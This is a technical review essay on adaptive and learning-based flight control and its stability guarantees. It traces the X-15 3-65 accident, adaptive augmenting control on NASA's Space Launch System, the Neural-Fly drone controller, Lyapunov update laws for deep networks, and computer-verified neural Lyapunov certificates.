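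Ground control had several signs of trouble, including noise in all the telemetry and Adams's report that he had lost the automatic damping in pitch and roll, but the flight controller kept telling him that his heading was good. Just after the peak, at about 261,000 feet, Adams took direct control of the steering rockets with a second stick. He did not correct the drift, and he steered as if the indicator were in its normal mode. He was also supposed to switch off the MH-96 at this point, and evidently forgot. Within a minute he reported a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) places the loss of control at 230,000 feet and close to five times the speed of sound.

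After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin, upside down in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their top speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

Barshi and colleagues name the untested motor as the trigger, and they think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. They list the MH-96 only as a contributing factor, but they also conclude that loads from its limit cycle destroyed the aircraft and that switching the controller off would probably have prevented the oscillation. The adaptive controller therefore did not start the accident, but it may well have removed the last chance of surviving it. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight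 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident up to then to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

### Would a proven design have recovered?

In 2008 Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight to find out what a modern adaptive controller would have done. They had no recorded flight data, so they worked from the radio transcript. They modeled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. With the MH-96 controlling it, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees in heading, left its path near the peak, spun and went into a limit cycle.

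They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller that has a stability proof. It combined fixed designs for ten points along the planned path with learned corrections, which it kept below a set size. It completed the flight despite the same failure. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

The simulation doesn't support such a broad claim. The 80% loss was an assumption, and Barshi and colleagues don't list a failed tail surface among the causes. The simulation also replaced the pilot with an automatic loop that used correct measurements to steer towards the planned path. Adams was flying by an instrument that he had probably misread, and a controller that follows commands perfectly would still have followed his commands.

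The proof also has gaps at the end of the flight. It applies to flight near the planned path, and the simulation could not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin, so neither provides much evidence about the dive in which the MH-96 did its damage. The new controller accounts for limits on how far a control surface can move, but the simulated actuators have no stated limit on how fast it can move, and that speed limit was central to the real oscillation.

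More narrowly, it is plausible that a controller that stayed out of the limit cycle would have given Adams some chance after the spin. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) are more careful about the cause in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, describing how the controller and the aircraft "might have led to" the crash.

### A multiplier on a controller that already works

NASA returned to adaptive control for the Space Launch System, the rocket of its Artemis moon programme. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. Engineers schedule the gains of the rocket's ordinary controller in advance for each part of the flight. The adaptive part multiplies that controller's output by a number $k$, separately for roll, pitch and yaw. When $k$ is 1, the adaptive part has no effect.

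Scheduled gains work well enough if the engineers' model of the rocket is accurate enough. In 1995 a Conestoga rocket failed because its designers had misjudged the frequency at which it would bend back and forth. The control system and the bending reinforced each other in a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation, until the steering ran out of hydraulic fluid. VanZwieten and colleagues count this among the losses that an adaptive component in the controller might have prevented.

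Without its limits, and with one filter simplified, the learning rule is

$$\frac{1}{c}\frac{dk}{dt} = K_e\, y_e - K_s\, y_s - (k - 1),$$

where $c$, $K_e$ and $K_s$ are constants. The signal $y_e$ grows when the rocket departs from a reference model, so the first term, the "up-gain", makes a sluggish rocket respond more strongly. The signal $y_s$ measures fast oscillation in the steering command, which can come from bending, sloshing fuel or overworked actuators. This second term, the "down-gain", lowers $k$, and the adaptive autopilots of the X-15 era inspired it. The last term is leakage towards 1. If $K_e y_e$ holds steady at 0.4 and nothing oscillates, $k$ settles at 1.4, and once the error has gone it returns to 1.

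In calm conditions, the leakage in this rule returns $k$ to 1. The MH-96 instead kept raising its gain until it detected an oscillation, so a quiet flight took it to the edge of instability. Leakage can cause bursts, but they are less of a worry here because it leads back to a complete working controller rather than to a gain of zero.

The team's guiding rule was "do no harm": the adaptive part should help in extreme conditions without adding unacceptable risk in normal ones. For this reason $k$ has to stay between 0.5 and 2. NASA's guideline already requires the ordinary loop to remain stable if its gain doubles or halves. Engineers write this as a margin of 6 decibels either way, since $20\log_{10} 2 \approx 6$. On a rocket that matches its model and meets the guideline, every constant $k$ in the range is therefore roughly within the margin. (The match would be exact if $k$ multiplied the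 whole control signal, but it multiplies only part of it.)

A changing $k$ can make a system unstable even if every constant value it takes would be safe. A weight on a frictionless spring oscillates without growing at any constant stiffness. But if the stiffness is 0.5 whenever the weight moves away from the centre and 2 whenever it moves back, each pass through the centre is twice as fast as the last. The usual 6-decibel margin assumes a constant gain, so it would not guard against this.

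### What the Lyapunov proof covers

NASA's Engineering and Safety Center and the rocket's engineers spent two years studying the stability of the adaptive part of the flight control. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) summarizes the results. The designers had based the learning rule on experience and engineering judgement, and when the team later tried to construct a Lyapunov proof for it, the rule did not fit the proof.

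Two of the changes the team needed make sense in light of the one-number controller. When the target is zero, that controller's learning rule cancels the term $-q x^2$ that the gain error $q$ adds to the rate of change of $V$. In the rocket, $k$ multiplied one signal while a different error signal drove the learning. If a signal $z$ other than $x$ drives the learning, the rule leaves $q(z^2 - x^2)$, which can have either sign, and the proof fails. So the team had to use the same signal in both places. They also had to square the error in the learning rule, because an unsquared error cannot cancel $x^2$. Another change moved the integral control, which removes lasting offsets, to a place where the theorem allows it.

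In the modified design, the up-gain alone drives the error to zero, even if the ordinary controller would be unstable by itself. With leakage, the error eventually stays within a bound. Both results depend on assumptions about the rocket that the team judged reasonable. The programme then adopted the recommended changes.

The proof leaves out the limits on $k$ and on the actuators, as well as the down-gain term, for which the team knew of no applicable stability technique. The team used describing functions for the down-gain, an older method that replaces a nonlinear part with its approximate response to a sine wave and predicts which oscillations could sustain themselves. Jeb Orr, who worked on both the rocket and the accident study, told NASA that the same method had explained the X-15's limit cycle, and that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found it.

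Other analyses covered further parts of the problem:

| Analysis | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Circle criterion, a test for gains that vary over time | how far $k$ could swing before a rocket that matches its model becomes unstable | how $k$ actually moves; it assumes a gain without memory |
| Stability margins from detailed simulation | about 5 decibels of extra gain margin on average, but about 5 degrees less phase margin | the rocket can fly through brief periods of instability unnoticed |
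| Random simulations that vary about 450 quantities | little effect on performance, even with most variations doubled | they hardly engage the adaptive part |
| 48 simulated emergencies | recovery from severe faults | faults that nobody thought of |

In one of the emergencies, the control system excites the rocket's bending. The steering actuators swing until they pass the point of failure if the adaptive part is off. When it is on, $k$ falls and the actuators survive, though they exceed their specified workload near the end.

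No single argument covers the whole system. The Lyapunov proof assumes that $k$ has no limits and changes according to only two of the three terms, while the circle criterion applies when $k$ is limited, without assuming any particular rule for how it changes. The case for flying the system therefore depends on combining these arguments, and much of the evidence that they can be combined comes from simulation.

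### From a fighter jet to Artemis I

In 2013 the team tested the software on an F/A-18 fighter whose own controls made it respond in pitch as slowly as the rocket. VanZwieten and colleagues report 95 rocket-like trajectories. In separate tests, the adaptive part also suppressed a structural vibration that the engineers had deliberately made unstable.

The rocket first flew on the uncrewed Artemis I mission on 16 November 2022. The adaptive part was on throughout the powered climb, and $k$ generally stayed within 10% of 1. In yaw, $k$ moved further from 1 between 110 and 130 seconds after lift-off, when the two solid boosters burn out, possibly unevenly. Simulations had predicted this change, and $k$ stayed within the simulated range. Roll showed more activity than expected later in the climb, which the team attributes to friction in the engine bearings.

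The flight is good evidence for "do no harm" but provides little evidence for rescue, because the rocket was never in trouble. The evidence for rescue comes from simulations and the F/A-18. Most of the published analysis is by people who worked on the system.

NASA does not mention the adaptive part in its preflight list of changes for Artemis II, the crewed mission of April 2026. The designers had kept the option of turning it off, so the list does not show whether it was active with astronauts aboard.

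### Limiting what the controller can learn

The MH-96 also had a maximum gain, but the autopilot reached it in thin air, and the same value was far above the critical gain once the air thickened. On the moon rocket, the limits apply to a multiplier on a gain that already suits the moment of flight, so the permitted range changes with flight conditions. A limit helps only if someone has shown that the values within it are safe in the conditions where the system will use them.

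With one number per axis, engineers can do much of that work before launch. In flight, the software applies the limits whatever the learning rule computes, so they hold even if the assumptions of the Lyapunov proof are false and nobody has noticed. The limits cannot guarantee that the range is still safe on a rocket that differs badly from its model, which is the situation the adaptive part is meant to handle.

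The restriction also limits how well the system can recover from failures. If the rocket's steering lost 80% of its effectiveness, as Dydek and colleagues assumed for one surface of the X-15, doubling the gain would restore it to only 40% of normal. Allowing more parameters to change would help with such failures but quickly make this kind of advance analysis impractical. Trying 20 values of each of the three multipliers takes 8,000 combinations, and with ten multipliers it would take about 10 trillion.

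## A drone that adapts a neural network in flight

Neural-Fly, a drone controller from the California Institute of Technology, uses a neural network in which only twelve numbers change in flight. The controller adjusts them 50 times a second. Engineers could not test every combination in advance, but a Lyapunov proof bounds the error in these numbers. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes the design and its flights in artificial winds of up to 12.1 metres per second (44 km/h).

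### Learned features and twelve coefficients

Wind pushes on a drone with a force $f$ that depends both on the wind and on how the drone is moving. Neural-Fly approximates it as

$$f \approx \phi(x)\,a.$$

Here $x$ contains the drone's velocity, attitude and rotor commands. The network $\phi$ has just under 7,000 weights and turns $x$ into four numbers, called features. Each of the three force components is a weighted sum of these features, so there are twelve coefficients $a$. The team trains the network before the flight and keeps its weights fixed afterwards. The features are meant to capture how air acts on the drone in any wind, and the coefficients are meant to capture the current wind.

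The team collected training data by flying the drone along random paths for two minutes at each of six constant wind speeds from 0 to 6.1 m/s. Each training step uses two batches of data from the same wind speed. It fits the coefficients to one batch by least squares, then adjusts the network so that those coefficients also predict the force in the other batch.

A drone leans into the wind, so the network could infer the wind from the tilt and encode it in the features. The features would then be wrong whenever the drone tilted steeply in light wind. To prevent this, the team trains a second network to predict the wind from the features, and penalizes the first network when those predictions are accurate. They also cap how fast the features can change with $x$. The features influence the next rotor commands, which are also inputs to the network, and the cap keeps this feedback loop from becoming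 unstable.

### Why the errors shrink

The controller subtracts the predicted force $\phi\hat a$ and applies feedback $-Ks$, where $s$ combines the errors in velocity and position. Sensors also supply a noisy measurement $y$ of the wind force. The update law for the coefficients is

$$\frac{d\hat a}{dt} = \underbrace{-\lambda \hat a}_{\text{leakage}} \; \underbrace{-\,P\phi^\top R^{-1}(\phi \hat a - y)}_{\text{prediction error}} \; \underbrace{+\,P\phi^\top s}_{\text{tracking error}}.$$

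Without the tracking-error term, this is a Kalman filter, a standard way to estimate changing quantities from noisy data. $P$ is the filter's running measure of uncertainty, and it makes the corrections larger for less certain coefficients. O'Connell and colleagues warn that simply attaching such a filter to a controller can destabilize the loop. The tracking-error term prevents this for the same reason the rule $dk/dt = gex$ worked for the one-number controller.

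The argument is easiest to follow with one coefficient and a mass of 1. Let $\tilde a = \hat a - a$ be the coefficient error, and let $d$ be the part of the wind force that no choice of coefficient can reproduce. Then

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -Ks - \phi\tilde a + d, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = -2\lambda P + Q - \frac{P^2\phi^2}{R},$$

where the designer picks $Q > 0$ according to how fast the wind changes. With $V = s^2 + \tilde a^2/P$, the tracking-error term cancels the product of $s$ and $\tilde a$, which leaves

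$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -2Ks^2 - \left(\frac{\phi^2}{R} + \frac{Q}{P^2}\right)\tilde a^2 + D.$$

$D$ collects everything that disturbs the system. It grows in proportion to the errors, while the negative terms grow with their squares, so $V$ falls whenever the errors are large. Both errors shrink exponentially until they are inside a ball around zero. For the full drone, the theorem bounds the final position error by the largest value over time of

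$$C_1\|d\| + C_2\|\epsilon\| + C_3\big(\lambda\|a\| + \|\dot a\|\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the measurement noise and $\dot a$ is the rate at which the best coefficients change.

The term $Q/P^2$ makes persistent excitation unnecessary here. When the feature $\phi$ is zero, the data contain no information about the coefficient and $\phi^2/R$ is zero, but $Q/P^2$ stays positive as long as $P$ is finite. Leakage limits the growth of $P$, so it levels off at $Q/2\lambda$. Without leakage, $P$ would grow at the rate $Q$ for as long as the feature was zero, and the damping would shrink toward zero.

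The drawback is the term $\lambda\|a\|$ in the bound. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the other constants and the feature are all 1, the estimate settles about 5% short of the true coefficient in a steady wind. If the feature then drops to zero, the estimate decays towards zero over tens of seconds. So the theorem bounds the coefficient error even without excitation, but the controller may still lose its estimate of the wind. This is less dangerous than it was for the unstable plant with one learned gain, because the feedback $-Ks$ keeps the position error bounded even when every coefficient is zero.

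### The test flights

The drone flew six laps of a 2.5-metre-wide figure-eight in each wind condition. O'Connell and colleagues compared Neural-Fly with an ordinary nonlinear controller, which corrects for wind by slowly adding up past errors, and with two established methods, INDI and L1 adaptive control. INDI and L1 both estimate the unknown force directly, without learned features. The table gives mean tracking errors in centimetres.

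| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly, constant features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

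The version with constant features uses the same kind of update law and has its own stability proof, so the gap between it and the full system comes from the learned features. With constant features, the coefficients have to equal the wind force itself, which changes throughout every lap. With good features, the coefficients change only when the wind does, so the learner follows a target that changes more slowly and the error ball is smaller.

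In other flights, the 85-cm-wide drone passed through 110-cm-wide gates in a wind of 3.1 m/s. Outdoors, with GPS and winds of up to 4.9 m/s, its mean error was 7.5 cm.

The last three columns of the table are for winds stronger than any in the training data. The theorem still holds there, but $d$ may be larger, and nobody knows before the flight by how much. An operator therefore can't use the bound to work out how many centimetres of clearance the drone needs. The software computes the prediction error $\phi\hat a - y$ at every step, so a monitor could treat a persistently large error as a sign that the features no longer fit.

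The proof also models a simpler drone than the one that flew. It assumes that the law runs continuously, that the commanded force acts at once, and that thrust has no limit. The real software and its communications add a delay of 15 to 30 milliseconds, and the drone has to tilt before it can push sideways. Lags of this kind destabilized the controllers in Rohrs' counterexample. During development, the simplest way of running the law in discrete steps sometimes made $P$ lose the positivity that the proof relies on, so the team changed the calculation.

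### Why changing every layer is harder

Neural-Fly's coefficients enter the force linearly, so a coefficient error has the effect $\phi\tilde a$, which the update law can cancel because the software has $\phi$. Errors in a network's inner weights can't be fully cancelled this way because their effect isn't linear. If the smallest possible two-layer network, $w_1 w_0 x$, has ideal weights $w_1 = 2$ and $w_0 = 3$ but both weights are currently 1, its output is $x$ instead of $6x$. A straight-line approximation at the current weights accounts for $3x$ of the missing $5x$. The other $2x$ comes from the product of the two weight errors, and no update law can cancel it unless those errors are known.

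The ideal weights are not unique either. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (Hart, Patil and colleagues, 2025) uses this same network to show that multiplying one weight by any positive number and dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. Weights of 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or 600 and 0.01 give the same output for every input. More varied inputs would have exposed the mistake of the learner that settled on weights of 2 and 2 instead of 3 and 1, but no input can distinguish these three pairs.

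Two weight settings with identical outputs can respond very differently to the next update. For $x = 1$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies a small output error by roughly $1 - \eta(w_0^2 + w_1^2)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, this factor is −0.3 at weights of 2 and 3, so the error shrinks, but about −36,000 at weights of 600 and 0.01. Weights that drifted along the curve of equivalent settings would show no change in behaviour until an update greatly amplified an error.

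A Lyapunov function that measures the distance to the ideal weights requires a single set of ideal weights. Hart and colleagues choose it by adding a penalty, $\sigma$ times the sum of squared weights, to the squared output error. In the example, if $x^2$ averages 1, a penalty of $\sigma = 1$ narrows the curve to two points, with both weights at $\sqrt 5$ or both at $-\sqrt 5$, and reduces the output to $5x$. Raising $\sigma$ to 6 makes the solution unique, but both weights are then zero, so the network always outputs zero. They acknowledge this tradeoff and settle for a local optimum.

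### Update laws for whole networks

Control engineers have had Lyapunov-based update laws for networks with one hidden layer since the 1990s. Some later designs updated the last layer of a deeper network in real time and retrained the inner layers periodically on stored data. In 2022 a group at the University of Florida derived update laws for every layer of a fully connected deep network. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Residual Neural Network (ResNet) Adaptive Control* (Patil, Le and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and extends it to residual networks, in which shortcuts add each block's input to its output.

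The method starts from the straight-line (Taylor) approximation, which the 2022 design applied one layer at a time. Let $\Phi(x,\theta)$ be the network, $\tilde\theta = \theta^* - \hat\theta$ the gap between the ideal and current weights, and $\Phi'$ the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Then

$$\Phi(x,\theta^*) - \Phi(x,\hat\theta) = \Phi'\tilde\theta + \text{remainder}.$$

The Lyapunov function is $V = \tfrac12\|e\|^2 + \tfrac12\tilde\theta^\top\Gamma^{-1}\tilde\theta$, where $e$ is the tracking error and $\Gamma$ sets the learning speed. In its rate of change, $e^\top\Phi'\tilde\theta$ couples the tracking error to the unknown weight error, and the update law

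$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt} = \Gamma\,\Phi'^\top e$$

cancels it. This is the one-number rule again, with the gradient in place of $x$.

The controller must still overcome the remainder and the gap between the ideal network and the real system, so it adds a push of fixed strength in whichever direction reduces the tracking error. If this push is stronger than the maximum combined size of the remainder and the gap, the error goes to zero.

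Shortcuts help because the gradient for an early layer is a product of factors, one for each later layer. Twenty factors of 0.1 multiply to $10^{-20}$, so the early weights barely move. A shortcut adds 1 to each factor, and twenty factors of 1.1 multiply to about 6.7. Patil and colleagues simulated a system with ten state variables and a network with 20 hidden layers and 2,000 weights. The residual network's tracking error was 64% lower than that of the same network without shortcuts. The weights of the network without shortcuts stayed almost constant even though its update law also came from a Lyapunov analysis, so a proof that $V$ never rises does not ensure that the network learns quickly.

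The comparison used the best run of each design out of 10,000 simulations with random starting weights, so it gives little idea of what to expect from a machine that has to start with whatever weights it gets.

### Assumptions about the ideal network

The proof assumes that some ideal network matches the real system to within a known error. Approximation theorems show that a large enough network can reach any accuracy, provided the state stays in a compact (closed and bounded) set. But Hart and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to bound the weights such a network needs. They let the designer choose the set of allowed weights first and accept whatever accuracy those weights can achieve.

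The system also has to remain in the compact set. Since $V$ cannot rise, the system stays there if it starts far enough inside, but that starting condition includes the weight error, which nobody can measure. Assuming a larger set as a precaution raises the bound on the remainder, so the controller needs a stronger push. Patil and colleagues offer leakage as an alternative that requires no known bounds. With leakage, the tracking error is only ultimately bounded, by 0.15 in their simulation.

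### Stored data and deliberate noise

Hart and colleagues also make the weights converge, at least to a neighbourhood of the ideal ones. Their controller stores past data points $x_i$ and reuses them in every update. The condition is that, from some time on, the smallest eigenvalue of

$$\sum_i \Phi'(x_i,\hat\theta)^\top\,\Phi'(x_i,\hat\theta)$$

stays above a fixed positive number. One sufficiently varied stretch of data can be enough for this, whereas persistent excitation demands variety forever.

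Software could check this condition directly, because everything in the sum is available while the system runs. Few other assumptions in this field can be checked that way. The check would have to be repeated, because the gradients change with the weights. Some networks cannot meet the condition with any data. For the network $w_1w_0x$, the eigenvalue is always zero because all the gradients are parallel. With 2,000 weights and ten outputs, the controller would have to store at least 200 points to meet the condition. If the condition fails, leakage and projection still keep the weights bounded.

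In simulations, the learned model of the system was 40.5% to 73.6% more accurate than a baseline's. The tracking error was about the same, so an operator watching only that error would not have seen the difference.

*LyLA-Therm* (Akbari, Patil and Dixon, 2025) adds random noise to the weight updates to seek informative data. The noise fades as the tracking error shrinks. In simulations of a system with five state variables, adding the noise reduced tracking errors by about 20%.

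The guarantee becomes weaker because the errors now stay within their bound only with a certain probability. Part of the calculated risk of leaving that bound comes from the noise, the leakage and the network's approximation error, and this part does not shrink with time. The controller must also add a correction proportional to the number of weights, so large networks need either very little noise or a very strong correction.

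### A stability claim for large networks

In *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented a proof intended for networks of any size, including transformers, the type behind language models. They show that layers influence each other's learning only through the shared output error, and that these influences cancel in a joint Lyapunov function. They also recognize that the output error can vanish while the weights are still wrong. Their theorem is that learning is asymptotically stable if the activation functions are strictly monotonic, the gradient for each layer never vanishes or changes sign, and the inputs are persistently exciting. The update law also includes leakage, which they call active damping.

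The proof by Shen and colleagues leaves out an effect of leakage. Leakage pulls the weights towards zero, so the equation for the weight error should contain a constant term that pushes the weights away from their ideal values, like $\lambda\|a\|$ in Neural-Fly's bound. With that term included, leakage keeps the weight error bounded but doesn't bring it to zero.

The three conditions also don't guarantee a unique solution. The network $w_1w_0x$ meets all three if its weights and inputs stay positive and the inputs don't decay to zero, yet it has a curve of equivalent solutions. The conditions make each layer's weights unique when the other layers are fixed, but they don't rule out changes in several layers that offset each other.

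Shen and colleagues tested no network of any size, and they write that their results still require experimental validation.

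## Neural networks that certify a controller's stability

People derived the Lyapunov functions for Neural-Fly and the deep-network controllers by hand, which was possible because the equations have a convenient form. Nobody has found a Lyapunov function for many other controllers, so researchers train a second neural network to act as the Lyapunov function $V$ and use a computer to prove that it meets the conditions throughout some region. In most of this work, the controller stops learning before the proof starts. The proof covers only that controller on that model of the machine, so a system that keeps learning needs a way to renew the proof.

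Two machines recur in these studies. The inverted pendulum is a rod that a motor balances upright. Its state is two numbers, the angle and its rate of change. The planar quadrotor is a drone that moves only in a vertical plane. Its state is six numbers: two for position, one for tilt, and the rate of change of each.

### Training with counterexamples

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained the controller and $V$ together in a loop with two parts. The first part, the learner, takes $N$ sampled states $x_i$ and minimizes

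$$\frac1N\sum_{i}\Big(\max(0,-V(x_i)) + \max(0,\dot V(x_i))\Big) + V(0)^2.$$

Here $\dot V(x)$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the controlled machine passes through the state $x$. It is the gradient of $V$ multiplied by the machine's equations of motion, so the program can compute it without simulating the machine.

The loss is zero when no sampled state violates a condition, but states between the samples may still violate one. The second part, the falsifier, therefore searches the whole region for a state where $V \le 0$ or $\dot V \ge 0$. It adds any such state it finds to the samples, and training resumes. The loop ends when the falsifier proves that the region contains no such state.

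For the pendulum, Chang and colleagues started with 500 random states and a standard linear controller. Training took 26 seconds and the falsifier took less than one. Their falsifier, a solver called dReal, may report a state that only comes close to a violation, which adds an extra training example, but when it finds no violations, none exist. For a hovering aircraft with six state variables, they had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in the solver.

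The proof would fail if $V$ had a second local minimum, because the gradient of $V$ is zero there, which makes $\dot V$ zero too. *PolarNet* (2026) avoids this with a network built to have only one minimum.

A similar problem occurs at the target, where both $V$ and $\dot V$ approach zero and rounding errors can flip their signs. The falsifier therefore leaves out a small ball around the target. In the final pendulum check, this ball has a radius of 0.2, which corresponds to a tilt of up to 11 degrees, so the solver has proved that the pendulum ends up near the upright position, but not that it converges to that position. In *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) prove convergence for two systems with two state variables each. They add a quadratic term to $V$, chosen so that the ball can be checked by hand, and use dReal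 to check the rest.

The gap can hide mistakes. In one example from Chang and colleagues, a vehicle follows a circular path, so it has to keep steering even when it is exactly on the path. But Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found that the published code used a controller that always outputs zero there. The target is therefore not an equilibrium, and the claimed convergence is false. $V$ might still fall everywhere outside the ball, in which case the vehicle would end up close to the path.

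### From a checked region to a region of attraction

Even if $V$ falls everywhere in a square, a machine that starts in the square may leave it. Suppose that $V = x^2 + 4y^2$ falls throughout the square where $x$ and $y$ lie between −1 and 1. The machine could start at $(0, 0.9)$, where $V = 3.24$, and drift to the edge at $(1, 0.5)$, where $V = 2$, with $V$ falling all the way. It could then continue into states that nobody has checked.

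The smallest value of $V$ on the edge is 1, so a machine that starts where $V$ is below 1 can never reach the edge. The ellipse $V < 1$ is therefore an invariant set. If $V$ falls everywhere except at the target, the ellipse is also part of the region of attraction. It covers 39% of the square. The rest may be just as safe in practice, but this $V$ is not enough to show it.

A neural network's level sets can fit the true region better than an ellipse does. On the pendulum, Chang and colleagues certified a region about three times as large as the one they obtained for the standard linear design. They also added a training term that favours wide level sets, and this term changed both the learned controller and $V$.

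### Sampling, falsification and proof

Li and colleagues check their controllers in three ways. The weakest is sampling, which means simulating the machine from random starting states to see whether it reaches the target. If a million simulations in a row succeed, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than three in a million random starts would fail, but we still don't know whether any particular start would.

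Falsification is a directed search that starts from many states and moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse, so it can find rare failures that random sampling would miss. It can still miss some failures itself, because only verification, the third check, covers every state.

The difference shows up in their tests on a cart that balances a pole. They trained the controllers in two stages, first to get them roughly working and then to remove counterexamples. After the first stage alone, the controllers passed the sampling check in every run but failed the directed search in every run. After both stages, they passed all three checks.

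On a full quadrotor with twelve state variables, more than a million sampled flights reached the target, but longer searches often still found states where $V$ rises. Such a violation shows that this $V$ is not a valid certificate, although the drone may still be stable.

### Why proof is costly

A grid with 200 points per axis has 40,000 points for the pendulum and 6.4 × 10¹³ for the planar quadrotor. At a million checks a second, checking the quadrotor's grid would take two years. Even if every point passed, this would not prove stability, because $V$ might rise between the points. Ruling that out requires a limit on how much $\dot V$ can change between nearby states. If $\dot V$ is −0.1 at some point and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, a check at that point covers only the states within 0.01 of it.

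Branch-and-bound methods compute an upper bound on $\dot V$ that holds throughout a box of states, instead of checking a uniform grid. If the bound is negative, $V$ decreases throughout the box, which needs no further checking. Otherwise, they split the box in two and check each half, so they need small boxes only where $V$ falls slowly or the bound is loose.

Satisfiability solvers such as dReal also discard boxes, but they start from a logical formula whose solutions are violations. They either find a solution or prove that none exists. This works for almost any equation, though the time grows quickly with the size of the network. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) used dReal to check only that $V$ is positive for the pendulum. The check took 0.06 seconds for a network with two layers, 55 seconds for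 three, and more than an hour for four.

Mixed-integer programs suit networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit is either on or off, so one yes-or-no variable describes it, and the rest of the network is linear. Thirty undecided units allow about a billion on-off patterns, although the solver can usually discard most of them. The machine's own equations are rarely linear, so *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) replaced them with another neural network that approximates them. Such a proof applies to the approximating network, and to the machine only as far as the approximation is accurate.

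In branch-and-bound, a great deal depends on how tight the bounds are. Let $\Phi$ be the rate at which $V$ falls, $x_m$ the centre of a box and $v$ the list of its half-widths. Wei and colleagues compare bounds of increasing precision, of which the first two are

$$\Phi(x) \ge \Phi(x_m) - K\|v\|, \qquad \Phi(x) \ge \Phi(x_m) - |\nabla\Phi(x_m)|\,v - \tfrac12 H\|v\|^2,$$

where $K$ limits the slope of $\Phi$ and $H$ its curvature. Suppose that $\Phi$ is 0.1 at the centre, its slope there is zero, and $K$ and $H$ are both 10. The first bound proves that $V$ falls in boxes with $\|v\|$ up to 0.01, and the second in boxes with $\|v\|$ up to 0.14. With boxes 14 times as wide, two dimensions need 200 times fewer of them, and six dimensions need 8 million times fewer.

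To keep $K$ and $H$ small, Wei and colleagues use Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than a chosen multiple of the change in the input. This limits what the networks can represent but makes them much easier to check.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hyperlyve* that checking a Lyapunov function made of ReLU units is co-NP-complete. Roughly, this means that anyone can quickly confirm a violation once it is found, but no known method can always quickly prove that there are none.

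### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made proofs practical for systems with more state variables. The times below are for checking a finished controller and exclude training.

| Work | Machine | State variables | What the check established | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | pendulum | 2 | region of attraction, up to a small set around the target | under 4 s |
| Li and colleagues | cart with pole | 4 | the same | 21 hours |
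| Li and colleagues | planar quadrotor | 6 | one invariant set, without convergence | 58 hours |
| Wei and colleagues | pendulum | 2 | ultimate boundedness under disturbances | 0.7 s |
| Wei and colleagues | planar quadrotor | 6 | the same | 8 minutes |
| Wei and colleagues | robot arm | 8 | the same | 9.5 hours |

The two teams used different networks and regions, so the gap between 58 hours and 8 minutes can't be attributed to the methods alone. Their comparisons with dReal are more direct. In Li and colleagues' tests, dReal took about 25 minutes or more on the same pendulum problems. Wei and colleagues report that it timed out on two of four pendulum trials and took about 16 minutes on the others.

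The strongest proofs cover smaller regions. Li and colleagues train on states both inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction, and expand the training area to include every state that successful trajectories pass through. For the planar quadrotor, this gave a region about 150,000 times as large as the best earlier result. But that region passed only the directed search, and the invariant set in the table is smaller.

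Part of the difficulty lies in the Lyapunov condition itself, since a good controller may have to move away from the target first. A pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly has to swing back and forth to gain momentum. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, therefore require only that a weighted average over the next $M$ steps be lower than the current value:

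$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i\,V(x_{t+i}) < V(x_t).$$

The weights $\sigma_i$ are nonnegative and average at least 1. At least one of the next $M$ values must then be below the current one, because otherwise the weighted average could not be below it.

For the system $x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t$, a controller that minimizes a discounted cost is stable whenever the discount factor exceeds 1/3. A one-step certificate built from that cost proves stability only for factors above 0.81. A two-step certificate lowers this threshold to 0.62.

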